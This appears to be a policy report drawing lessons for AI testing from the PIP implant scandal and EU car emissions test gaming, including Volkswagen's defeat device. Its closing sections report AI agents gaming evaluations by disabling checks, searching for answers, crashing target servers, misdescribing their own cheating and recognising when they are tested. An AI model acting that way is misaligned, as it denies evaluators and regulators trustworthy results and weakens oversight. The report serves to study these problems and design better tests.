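
| Failure at PIP | Rule in the 2017 regulation | Equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIP knew when auditors would come | An unannounced audit at least every five years | Visits and requests for records without notice |
| Nobody compared gel purchases with output | For the highest-risk devices, auditors check quantities of materials against finished products where appropriate | Comparing the tests a developer reports with computer logs and bills |
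| Nobody tested the implants | Sample tests at unannounced audits | Attacking the model as well as reading the test reports |
| Auditors grew close to the company | As a rule, a lead auditor audits the same maker for at most three years running | The same limit |
| One country vetted the notified body | Joint assessment before designation | Outside experts help to license testers |

The minimum of one surprise audit every five years is rather low. PIP used the unapproved gel for about seven and a half years, so that schedule would have guaranteed only one surprise audit in that time, possibly several years after the fraud began. Comparing PIP's purchases with its output would have exposed the fraud at any ordinary audit from late 2004 onwards.

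### The cost in capacity

Joint assessments reduced the number of notified bodies. Assessors found weaknesses in areas such as clinical expertise, and some bodies stopped certifying medical devices or lost part of their scope. The number of bodies fell from 78 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by the time the EU adopted the 2017 regulation. The regulation then required every remaining body to apply again under tougher criteria. Only about 20 had succeeded when it took effect in May 2021, but about 50 had by 2025.

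The remaining bodies also had more work, because manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. An application often took more than a year. Some manufacturers dropped products that sold in small numbers, and heart specialists warned that they might lose catheters made for newborns.

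In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for devices with old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for most high-risk devices, and to the end of 2028 for others, provided that the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate in time. An implant can therefore stay on sale until the end of 2027, 17 years after the PIP scandal, on a certificate that a notified body issued under the old directive. The EU made licensing stricter to protect patients, but the shortage this helped to create has delayed that protection.

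In December 2025 the Commission proposed another revision of the device rules. Among other changes, the proposal would end the fixed five-year life of certificates and have notified bodies review devices periodically according to their risk. It went to Parliament and the Council, which must both approve it.

Experience with the designation reforms supports them less clearly than their logic suggests. The delays are easy to count, but nobody knows how many dangerous devices the stricter bodies have stopped. However, much of the delay came from requiring every tester to reapply and every old product to get a new certificate in the same few years, which a law can avoid while still licensing testers strictly.

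### Whether victims can sue the tester

The women with PIP implants turned to TÜV Rheinland for compensation because PIP was bankrupt. PIP's insurer had capped cover at €3 million, or about €460 for each victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. The lawsuits have gone on for more than a decade, with rulings for both sides.

| Date | Court | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
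| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV Rheinland liable; €3,000 each to 1,700 women as a first payment |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| February 2017 | EU Court of Justice, *Schmitt* | No general duty to make surprise visits; national law decides on liability |
| June 2017 | Germany's highest civil court | Elisabeth Schmitt's claim dismissed |
| October 2018 | France's highest civil court | Overturns the 2015 ruling |
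| February 2020 | Germany's highest civil court | Patients can sue a notified body in principle |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Liable to more than 13,000 women |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | France's highest civil court | Confirms that TÜV Rheinland was at fault; sends questions of damage to Lyon |
| January and June 2024 | France's highest civil court | Confirms that a certifier can be liable for not making surprise visits |

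Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to deal with the problem. The Court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law.

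Under this rule, a tester that doesn't look at the records is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to look. The German appeal court in Schmitt's case thought regular announced visits were enough when there was no suspicion. The French courts had different facts before them and found that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department from November 2004 onwards, so evidence of the missing gel was in records the auditors had access to.

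TÜV Rheinland's lawyers replied that the shortfall was hard to spot, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from the many materials PIP bought, allow for stocks and cancelled orders, and match the remainder to the number of implants. That would be a reasonable defence if PIP had bought 10% too little, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none. In a second ruling on the same day in May, the Cour de cassation (2023) pointed to other warnings. The auditors had repeatedly recorded significant problems with sterilisation and the handling of complaints, but played them down and recommended keeping the certificate. They had also grown closer to PIP over time.

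TÜV Rheinland maintains that it was a victim too, and French criminal courts agreed that PIP had defrauded it. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants. Both points are true, but an auditor is still responsible for following up what it has already seen, even if it was deceived.

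The two countries have reached very different results. In November 2023 TÜV Rheinland announced that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 decisions in its favour. It called the German courts unanimous, without mentioning the Bundesgerichtshof's 2020 ruling in a case where a health insurer sought about €50,000 for operations on 26 women. The court rejected the argument that the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland protected patients, but it held that patients could sue for a breach of the rules on notified bodies and sent the case back to the lower court.

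In France, the sums awarded have grown. An appeal court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports a further judgment in favour of 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, many of them British. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) dates the latest rulings from France's highest civil court to January and June 2024.

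Liability this slow and uncertain probably does little to make auditors more careful in their daily work. It might do more if the law listed the checks a tester must always make. A victim would then only have to show that the tester had skipped one and that this had contributed to the harm, and a careful tester would know in advance how to avoid liability. For AI, a useful middle course between unlimited liability and the FRONTIER Act's legal shield for verifiers would be to keep the shield only for testers who made every listed check. The law should also require enough insurance to pay each victim more than a token sum.

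### Who would license AI testers

When a country designates a notified body under the AI Act, the Commission and other countries have between two weeks and two months to object, but the Act doesn't require the joint assessment that the EU now requires for medical devices. Notified bodies must audit AI providers periodically, but the Act doesn't require unannounced audits. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are therefore closer to its device rules before the PIP reforms than after them. The outside evaluators who test general-purpose models under the Code of Practice don't need a licence.

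In the United States, a single national licensing authority, such as the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, would stop testers from shopping around for an easy licence. If states license AI auditors separately and accept each other's licences, they will recreate the problem that joint assessments solved in Europe. Even a single authority would benefit from outside assessors, since few civil servants have attacked a frontier model. It could borrow them from another country's AI institute, which has less reason to favour American firms.

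Accreditation bodies already have a standard for some AI auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers areas such as auditors' competence and how long an audit should take. It doesn't cover testing a model, so an organisation could meet it without employing anyone who can jailbreak a chatbot. A law that accepted this standard as the qualification for adversarial testers would repeat the arrangement at PIP, where a qualified auditor certified the quality system without anyone testing the product.

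A practical exam would be a better qualification. The authority could hide faults in models and ask applicants to find them, and could later check licensed testers the same way. Suppose that a good team finds 80% of such faults and a poor team 40%, and that the faults are unrelated and equally hard to find. In an exam with ten faults and a pass mark of seven, the good team would pass about 88% of the time and the poor team about 5%. If the pass mark were nine, the poor team would almost never pass, but the good team would pass only 38% of the time. With twenty faults and a pass mark of thirteen, the good team would pass 97% of the time and the poor team 2%. A longer exam therefore separates the teams better than a higher pass mark, which mostly excludes testers the regulator needs.

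Supervisors could also adapt the check on PIP's gel. If a developer reports 40,000 attacks on a new model but the computers that ran it logged only 5,000 test conversations, the tester can see that something is wrong without understanding any of the attacks. If the developer rents its computers, the tester can check the figure against the cloud company's bill, as inspectors could have checked PIP's against NuSil's delivery records. A developer that owns its data centres has no such supplier, so the tester would need direct access to the logs. The check also shows only that the tests took place, not whether they were any good.

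### Strict licensing or enough testers

The case for strict licensing is that a bad certificate can be worse than none. The Cour de cassation observed that the CE mark gives users confidence that the product has undergone strict checks, and surgeons around the world had that assurance when they implanted PIP's product. If an incompetent tester clears an AI model, the developer's customers may drop precautions they would otherwise take. An authority will also find it harder to withdraw a licence from an established tester with many clients than to refuse one at the start.

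The argument against licensing testers is that qualified people are scarce. The specialists include small research groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Traditional inspection companies are entering the field. TÜV Rheinland (2026) reports that it owns a stake in TÜV AI.Lab, founded in 2023, which works on standards and tests for AI. Licensing criteria that require both an accredited laboratory and long experience in adversarial testing of language models might leave no one eligible.

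Drafters can estimate the shortage of testers before setting a deadline. Suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each model needs tests for four kinds of risk, for a total of 160 tests. If a test takes one team three weeks and a team works 45 weeks a year, each team can do 15 tests, so the work would take 11 teams. With only four licensed teams, 100 tests would be left undone in the first year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so if the wait were as long as it is for medical devices, models would be replaced before they were tested. Legislators would face pressure to postpone the duty or to waive it, as the Code of Practice already does for developers who can't find a qualified evaluator.

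The medical device reforms suggest a way to avoid this. The authority should start licensing at least a year before the testing duty begins, and the duty should at first cover only the few most capable models. It can license teams for one kind of risk at a time, so that a team strong in biology doesn't have to prove it can also test for cyberattacks. New teams could work under a provisional licence while a second team repeats part of each of their tests. Requirements on independence, record-keeping and honesty should be strict from the first day, because they don't depend on rare skills. Requirements for laboratory procedures and formal accreditation can become stricter as the profession grows.

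## How car makers beat the emissions test, and what repaired it

Even a competent and independent laboratory will produce a misleading result if the manufacturer knows exactly what it will measure and can prepare the product for it. Car makers in the EU lowered their test results for carbon dioxide, which depend directly on how much fuel a car burns, mostly by using leeway in the test rules. Volkswagen used illegal software to lower its results for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of gases that damage the lungs. The EU responded with a new laboratory test, a test on public roads and a fuel meter in every new car with an engine.

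### The old laboratory test

Until 2017, new car models took a test called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published trace that set its speed for every second. The test covered 11 km in just under 20 minutes, with four identical rounds of gentle town driving and one faster section that briefly reached 120 km/h. In the town rounds, the driver took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, far longer than most people take when a traffic light turns green. Because every car followed the same trace, buyers could compare results, but engineers could also tune an engine to use little fuel at exactly those speeds.

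Makers could also prepare the car. Before the laboratory test, they let it coast in neutral on a track and measured how quickly it slowed down. The laboratory then set the resistance of the rollers to match, so a car that coasted further had an easier test. According to Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, makers taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and overinflated the tyres. They also removed optional equipment to save weight. The rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car.

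The procedure also let makers start the test with a full battery, so that the engine used less fuel to charge it, and declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the one the laboratory measured. A car that measured 104 grams per kilometre could therefore have an official rating of 100. Each freedom made little difference alone, but five savings of 4% each would together lower a rating by about 18%. The laboratory could record every step accurately and still produce a figure that drivers would not match on the road.

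### Measuring the test gap

The test gap is the difference between road and test values, as a share of the test value:

test gap = (road value − test value) / test value

If a car's official consumption is 4.0 litres per 100 km but it uses 5.6 when its owner drives it, the gap is 1.6 / 4.0, or 40%. A gap of 100% means the car uses twice its official figure, and a gap of 400% means it uses five times that figure.

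Some gap between test and road results would exist even if every maker behaved perfectly. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a research review, lists side winds, rain and hills as influences that earlier work had neglected. The size of the gap in any one year is therefore weak evidence of gaming. A gap that keeps widening is much stronger evidence, because unchanging factors such as hills can't explain the growth.

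The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, tracked the gap for years using records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. *From Laboratory to Road* (2019), its last edition about the old test, covers about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The average gap rose from about 8% for cars from 2001 to 39% for cars from 2017, with most of the increase after 2009. According to the 2016 edition, by 2015 drivers had received less than half of the fuel savings implied by official figures since 2001.

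### Gaming grew when the rating began to matter

The economists Reynaert and Sallee looked for the reason in records from a Dutch fuel-card company. At each fill-up, the pump recorded the litres and the driver typed in the car's mileage. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million transactions by 266,000 drivers. For each transaction, they divided the litres by the distance driven since the previous fill-up and compared the result with the car's official rating.

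The gap stayed between roughly 12% and 20% for models released between 1998 and 2006, but was almost 55% for those released in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the EU began regulating carbon dioxide was false.

The timing suggests that the gap widened because fines and taxes came to depend on the NEDC rating. The rating had appeared on labels and in advertisements for about a decade before 2007, so makers already had a commercial reason to lower it, yet the gap was fairly stable. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average rating of the cars each maker sells. No maker met it at the time, and without changes to their cars they would have owed fines averaging €1,250 per vehicle. Over the next few years, several countries also tied car taxes to the rating. The gap began to rise steeply in the same period.

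The limit came in gradually and applied to every maker, so there is no untouched group for comparison. But Reynaert and Sallee rule out many of the other explanations. The increase remains when they compare versions of the same model and allow for the date of driving, annual distance and fuel type. Allowing for the car's age as well reduces it from 41 to 34 percentage points, which is still large. The increase also appears at all ten of the biggest brands in the data, with Renault, Toyota and Ford showing the largest gaps.

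Most of the drivers had company cars and employers who usually paid for the fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the measured gap too large in every year, but it would explain the gap's growth only if company drivers became steadily more wasteful. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) has since concluded that the fuel-card data represent the Dutch fleet well.

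In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers on balance gain from gaming once a strict limit is in force. Gaming is cheaper for the maker than meeting the limit honestly, and part of the saving reaches buyers as lower prices. This outweighs what they lose by choosing a car on bad information, though the extra carbon dioxide harms everybody. The limit also roughly triples the profit that a single maker can earn by gaming while its competitors stay honest. A regulator that attaches a large penalty to a test result therefore can't count on the market to prevent gaming.

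### Volkswagen's defeat device

The carbon dioxide limit applies to a maker's average, but each car must also stay below a NOx limit, currently 80 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars. Meeting this limit has drawbacks in everyday use. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. Other systems use extra fuel or a urea solution that somebody has to refill.

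Volkswagen avoided these costs with a defeat device, a design element that senses test-like conditions and makes the product perform better in them than in normal use. The software in its diesel cars identified the test from signals that the car's computer already received. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still, and the car's speed matches the test's published speed trace. The US Environmental Protection Agency also listed air pressure and how long the engine had been running among the signals. The software ran the emission controls fully while the signals fitted a test, and weakened the controls when the signals stopped fitting. Any product that runs software could use the same method, including an AI model.

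Repeating the approval test would not have exposed the cheating. European approval tests measured NOx only in the laboratory, where the instruments worked and the car's emissions were low, so even a diligent technician would have passed the car every time.

The discovery began when the ICCT set out to show Europe that diesel cars could meet the stricter US limits for NOx in ordinary driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who in 2013 attached portable instruments to the exhausts of three diesel cars in California and drove them through cities, over hills and along motorways. They also drove one of the cars to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit.

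The researchers also had the cars tested on rollers at a laboratory of California's air regulator, where both Volkswagens passed. Faulty cars would probably have failed there too, and the BMW's results made it unlikely that the instruments or the routes were to blame. The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating when they published the study in May 2014. Regulators spent more than a year questioning Volkswagen, which blamed technical problems and offered a software update that didn't solve them. In September 2015 it admitted to the device, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

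Using a few instruments and three cars, the engineers therefore found what thousands of approval tests had missed. They needed permission to use the car in a way its makers had not prepared for, but not access to Volkswagen's software.

### Where a legal flexibility becomes cheating

Taping over a door seam and installing Volkswagen's software both lower emissions in the test but not on the road. The tape exploits a gap in the test procedure, while the software is a defeat device, which EU law has long banned. But the ban has an exception for devices that protect the engine from damage, and car makers relied on it heavily.

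Volkswagen's repair for European cars removed the two settings, but the exhaust recirculation was still fully effective only when the outside temperature was between 15°C and 33°C, a range that covered the laboratory tests. In July 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this "thermal window" was also a defeat device, since Europeans often drive in colder weather. A maker could use the exception only to prevent sudden, serious damage that would make driving dangerous, and could not use it for a device that operated during most of the year.

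The Court's reasoning compares a product's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in normal use, regardless of how the software works. This gives drafters a better rule than a list of forbidden tricks. But someone still has to measure behaviour in normal use to apply the rule, and the EU only began requiring this for NOx in 2017.

### A more realistic laboratory test

The Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) replaced the NEDC for new models in September 2017 and became compulsory for nearly all new cars a year later. The test takes 30 minutes, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h, with harder acceleration and less time stationary than the NEDC. It also removes some of the freedom car makers had under the old test. For example, the laboratory corrects the result if the battery loses charge during the test, and the rating takes account of the weight and air resistance of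 optional equipment.

ICCT researchers expected the new procedure to cut the gap roughly in half, according to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017). Peter Mock, who ran the ICCT's European office, also warned that the procedure had new loopholes and that the gap could grow again.

Within a year, makers were gaming the new test to raise their emissions figures. The EU planned to set its targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from each maker's WLTP figures for 2021, so a high starting figure would make the targets easier to reach. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that some makers were raising their results, for instance by starting the test with a flat battery or switching off the system that stops the engine at red lights. They were also declaring higher values than the laboratory measured. A drafter who looked only for results that were too good would have missed these tactics.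 The EU then based the starting figures on measured values.

*On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a later ICCT report, compares the gap under the old test and the WLTP using the same road data, the fuel logs that German drivers keep on the website Spritmonitor. The gap peaked at about 37% for cars of 2016 under the old test, and was 11% to 12% for WLTP cars registered between 2021 and 2023. These figures exclude plug-in hybrids.

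That gives buyers and regulators much better information, but the WLTP didn't make any car burn less fuel. It mainly raised the official figures towards the real ones. The trace also remains fixed and public, so engineers can still tune for it.

### Testing on the road

For NOx, the main repair was the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test. A technician mounts a portable analyser on the back of the car, connects it to the exhaust and drives on public roads for 90 to 120 minutes. About a third of the distance is in town, a third on country roads and a third on motorways. The law sets ranges for temperature, altitude and driving style, but it doesn't prescribe the route. Traffic and weather also make every trip different.

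The Commission had been preparing this test since 2011, by which time its own scientists had measured high NOx emissions on the road. The test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. Because it uses neither rollers nor a known speed trace, software that looks for them cannot detect it. A maker could still program a car to pollute more outside the range of conditions the test permits, such as in extreme cold, although the ban on defeat devices applies there too.

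Before the RDE test, the ICCT found that modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. Diesels approved under the new test have emitted much less when measured on the road. Makers achieved this by installing better exhaust treatment and keeping it running, so the test changed the cars as well as their ratings.

### The conformity factor

At first, the EU loosened the 80-milligram limit for the road test by multiplying it by a conformity factor, which allows for the difference between road and laboratory tests. The first factor was 2.1, so a diesel could emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road. The next was 1.43, which lowered the road limit to about 114 milligrams.

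| Conformity factor | Ceiling for a diesel car on the road | New models from | All new cars from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 | September 2019 |
| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | January 2020 | January 2021 |
| 1.10 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 | September 2024 |

A car that emitted 150 milligrams per kilometre, almost 90% over the limit that Parliament and the member states had set, would have passed in 2018 but would fail under either of the later factors.

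The first factor allowed for portable instruments being less accurate than laboratory ones and gave makers time to redesign their cars. The factor of 1.43 was meant to allow only for instrument error, with 1 for the limit and 0.43 for the possible error. Some margin is fair, because otherwise a car that meets the limit could fail through a faulty reading. But a margin this wide also lets a car pass when it is well over the limit, and engineers can design cars to meet only the looser limit.

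The cities of Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had in effect raised a limit that only the legislature could change. It annulled the factors but left them in force for a transitional period. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed, and the factors continued to apply during the appeal. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment because it found that the rules did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue, so it never decided whether the Commission had exceeded its powers.

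The case was about who may decide how far a product can exceed a limit and still pass. If lawmakers set the limit but leave the margin to an agency, the agency can in effect more than double the limit without amending it. The EU did, however, review the margin as instruments improved, and those reviews cut it from 0.43 to 0.10. A law could require such reviews and allow a margin only for proven measurement error. If makers need more time, the law can give them a later deadline rather than a wider margin.

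### A meter in every car

The RDE test has no limit for carbon dioxide, so the official figure still comes from the laboratory. To check that figure, the EU has required a fuel-consumption meter in new cars since 2021. The meter records the car's lifetime fuel use and distance. Makers collect the readings when a car comes in for repairs, or wirelessly if the car has a connection. Since 2023, inspectors have also collected them at periodic roadworthiness tests, unless the owner objects.

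The European Environment Agency publishes the results. Its latest dataset, from September 2026, covers about nine million cars and 900,000 vans. That is about seven times as many cars as in the ICCT's last study of the old test. The meters also don't depend on volunteers to record their mileage.

Díaz and colleagues used almost eight million of the earlier records and found that the gap for cars with combustion engines, including ordinary hybrids, was 18% for those registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. This is higher than the 11% to 12% in the German fuel logs, probably because the logs come mainly from private drivers and leave out most company cars. It would therefore be wrong to compare the old 39% with the new 19% and attribute the difference to the WLTP.

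The small increase since 2021 is weak evidence of new gaming. The sample included 42% of the cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023, because newer cars had been to a garage less often. The increase is still worth watching, because the German logs show a similar upward trend.

Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars with an engine, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1%. Almost all of the real progress in those years came from fully electric cars.

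The meters also have a weakness, because the car maker installs them and collects many of the readings. ICCT's *Coming Back to Reality* (2022) stresses that the data are useful only if the meters are accurate. Makers have to prove that they are at type-approval and in production checks. Independent fuel measurements on the road would be a better safeguard, because a meter that is accurate on rollers could be less accurate elsewhere.

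### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from a socket, and an engine for when it runs out. The laboratory measures emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one, then combines them using a "utility factor", the share of driving that the rules assume to be electric:

official value = utility factor × charged value + (1 − utility factor) × empty value

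For plug-in hybrids registered from 2021 to 2023, the rules assumed that 84% of driving was electric on average, according to the campaign group T&E (Transport & Environment). The meters showed 27%. A hypothetical car might emit nothing on battery power and 160 grams per kilometre on its engine. If 84% of its driving is assumed to be electric, its official value is about 26 grams per kilometre. At 27%, the value would be about 117 grams, more than 350% higher, even though the laboratory measured the car's emissions perfectly in both modes.

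Real plug-in hybrids emit more than the one in the example, because the engine often switches on to help the electric motor. T&E puts their emissions in electric mode at 68 grams per kilometre. Including these emissions in the example raises the road value to about 135 grams per kilometre.

Díaz and colleagues found that the gap between road and test emissions for plug-in hybrids grew from 265% for cars of 2021 to 401% for cars of 2023. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* has the newest figures, from official data on 220,000 cars registered in 2024. These plug-in hybrids emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test, a gap of about 500%. Ordinary combustion cars emitted 169 grams, so the plug-in hybrids were only 14% cleaner. T&E campaigns against counting plug-in hybrids towards climate targets, but the numbers come from the makers'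 own meters, and the ICCT's results for earlier years are similar.

The EU had already lowered the assumed electric share once and planned to do so again on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing the change until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). Member states and the European Parliament can still object. LeRaffl, an anonymous data blogger, reports in *Good on Paper* (2026) that a committee of the member states will vote on 8 December.

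The Commission argues that the delay gives makers time to invest and encourages them to build cars with longer electric ranges. Germany's car industry association says it will help suppliers. A longer range helps drivers who charge every night, but the main reason for the gap is that owners charge less than the rules assume. The delay rewards makers for fitting bigger batteries whether or not owners charge them, and it removes a reason for makers to find out why some owners don't plug in.

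### What Euro 7 adds

Euro 7, the EU's newest set of vehicle emission rules, has applied to new models since 29 November 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later. It concentrates on brakes, tyres and batteries and does not tighten the rules on carbon dioxide from the exhaust (Euronews, *New cars to comply with European law regulating tyres and brakes*, 2026). It sets the first legal limits on particles from brakes and tyres, and a minimum capacity that electric car batteries must keep (The Portugal Brief, *From 29 November, Europe Starts Counting the Particles That Come Off Your*, 2026).

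Its most important change to testing is continuous monitoring. Cars must carry systems that track exhaust emissions during normal use, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. The detailed rules from the European Commission (2025) also cover a system that warns the driver when emissions are too high. A road test checks a few cars for a couple of hours each, while a monitor can reveal a fault that appears after five years or only in winter.

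Cars must also send their fuel-meter readings to the maker wirelessly, so regulators should have data on new models much sooner than they do now. Fully electric cars are exempt from fuel and energy reporting in the first stage. Díaz and colleagues want to end that exemption, since electric cars have official consumption figures too.

Euro 7 still lets makers show compliance with several requirements by their own declaration, including the durability of emission controls and the on-board diagnostic system, according to MarkLines' *The details of Ricardo EMLEG*. This saves laboratories from repeating long and expensive tests, but durability is among the easiest claims for a maker to overstate, because nobody else will know for years whether it is true.

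### Which repair did most

The road test did the most to fix NOx testing. It removed the fixed conditions that Volkswagen's software relied on and made it cheaper to build a clean car than to disguise a dirty one. The WLTP alone would not have achieved this, since engineers can program software to recognise a new speed trace as easily as an old one.

The WLTP produced the largest single fall in the gap for carbon dioxide. The meters may matter more in the long run, but so far they have only been used to measure the gap. EU law required the Commission to assess, by 2026, a mechanism that would adjust makers' results from 2030 if the gap kept growing. Díaz and colleagues think the data would allow the mechanism to start in 2027.

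Suppose a maker's cars officially emit an average of 100 grams per kilometre but emit 18% more on the road, or 118 grams. If the gap grows to 22% while the official value stays the same, they emit 122 grams on the road. Under such a mechanism, the regulator would then lower the maker's next target by about 3% to cancel the increase. The maker would no longer gain anything from a saving that appeared only in the laboratory, and the regulator would not have to discover how the maker had produced it.

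Until the EU adopts this, a maker can still meet its carbon dioxide target with improvements that appear only in the test. Plug-in hybrids are the clearest case, because the Commission has the road data and knows which assumption is wrong, but has proposed to keep using that assumption for three more years.

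## Keeping AI tests from being prepared for

Car makers needed engineers to find the weak points of the emissions test and exploit them. An AI developer can prepare for a test in much the same way, by training its model on the questions. But a model can also get a good result without anyone planning it, by exploiting a mistake in the task or its grading, or by behaving better when it recognises a test. These problems need different remedies. New questions will expose a developer that trained its model on the old ones, for example, but they won't fix a faulty grader.

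### Training on the questions

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama-4 Maverick in LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models through head-to-head comparisons, and it briefly came second. Meta released a different version to the public (Ferrara 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*), so anyone who chose the public version because of the ranking was relying on another model's results. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

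Developers can also train on a test by accident, because benchmarks end up in the text they collect for training. According to *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on GPT-4 that this had happened with several standard benchmarks. A rising score may then reflect either greater ability or familiarity with the questions.

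A developer that receives a list of successful attacks from red-teamers should train its model to resist them, since that is the purpose of red-teaming. After that training, resisting those prompts is only weak evidence that the model will resist other attacks.

### Exploiting the task or its grading

Suppose a tester asks an AI agent to repair a faulty program. A second program grades the work by running a set of checks. If the agent disables the checks, it can get full marks without repairing anything.

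In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, for cases of cheating by AI agents. On a well-known coding benchmark, agents succeeded by looking up later versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. In at least 4.8% of runs on a cybersecurity benchmark, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI counts all of this as cheating, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. It explains in its *Background* that a measurement loses its validity when the solution departs from the evaluator's intent, so the model's intent doesn't matter.

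CAISI also reports larger effects that other testers found. Scale AI caught models searching online for the answers to benchmark questions, and blocking a website that hosted many of them lowered performance by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases.

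Newer models still cheat on tests. Every model that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined for cheating in its cybersecurity tests had attempted it at least some of the time. Asking the model afterwards is a poor safeguard because, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, which slows its work.

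Cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures aren't comparable with CAISI's, which count only runs where cheating produced a successful solution. But the spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, and AISI likewise attributes the differences it found largely to training methods.

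Cheating by a model can make a test result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

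| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR, the outside tester, considered none of these figures robust. It had to rely partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the developer, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. If a law set a threshold at 50 hours, the scoring rule would determine whether the model crossed it, so the tester should have to choose the rule before seeing the results.

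CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests three remedies. The first is to have AI tools sort through transcripts and people confirm the findings, because spot checks easily miss rare behaviour. CAISI's tools worked better when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

Evaluators should also close loopholes and state the rules clearly. CAISI's rules were too loose in some places and too strict in others. One rule banned looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although human researchers routinely download the source code to study it. An agent that obeyed such a rule might look less capable than it would be in real use.

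The third remedy is to document what tools and internet access each benchmark allows. CAISI discovered that it had been running a coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. All three practices are a small burden compared with the harm of a wrong result, and a law could require them.

### When a model recognises a test

The danger is that a model will behave more safely when it recognises a test. If it identifies every test but behaves the same way everywhere, its results are still valid.

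It is now common for AI models to recognise when they are being tested. Ferrara cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from ordinary use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Anthropic reports that the internal workings of its Claude Sonnet 5 appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

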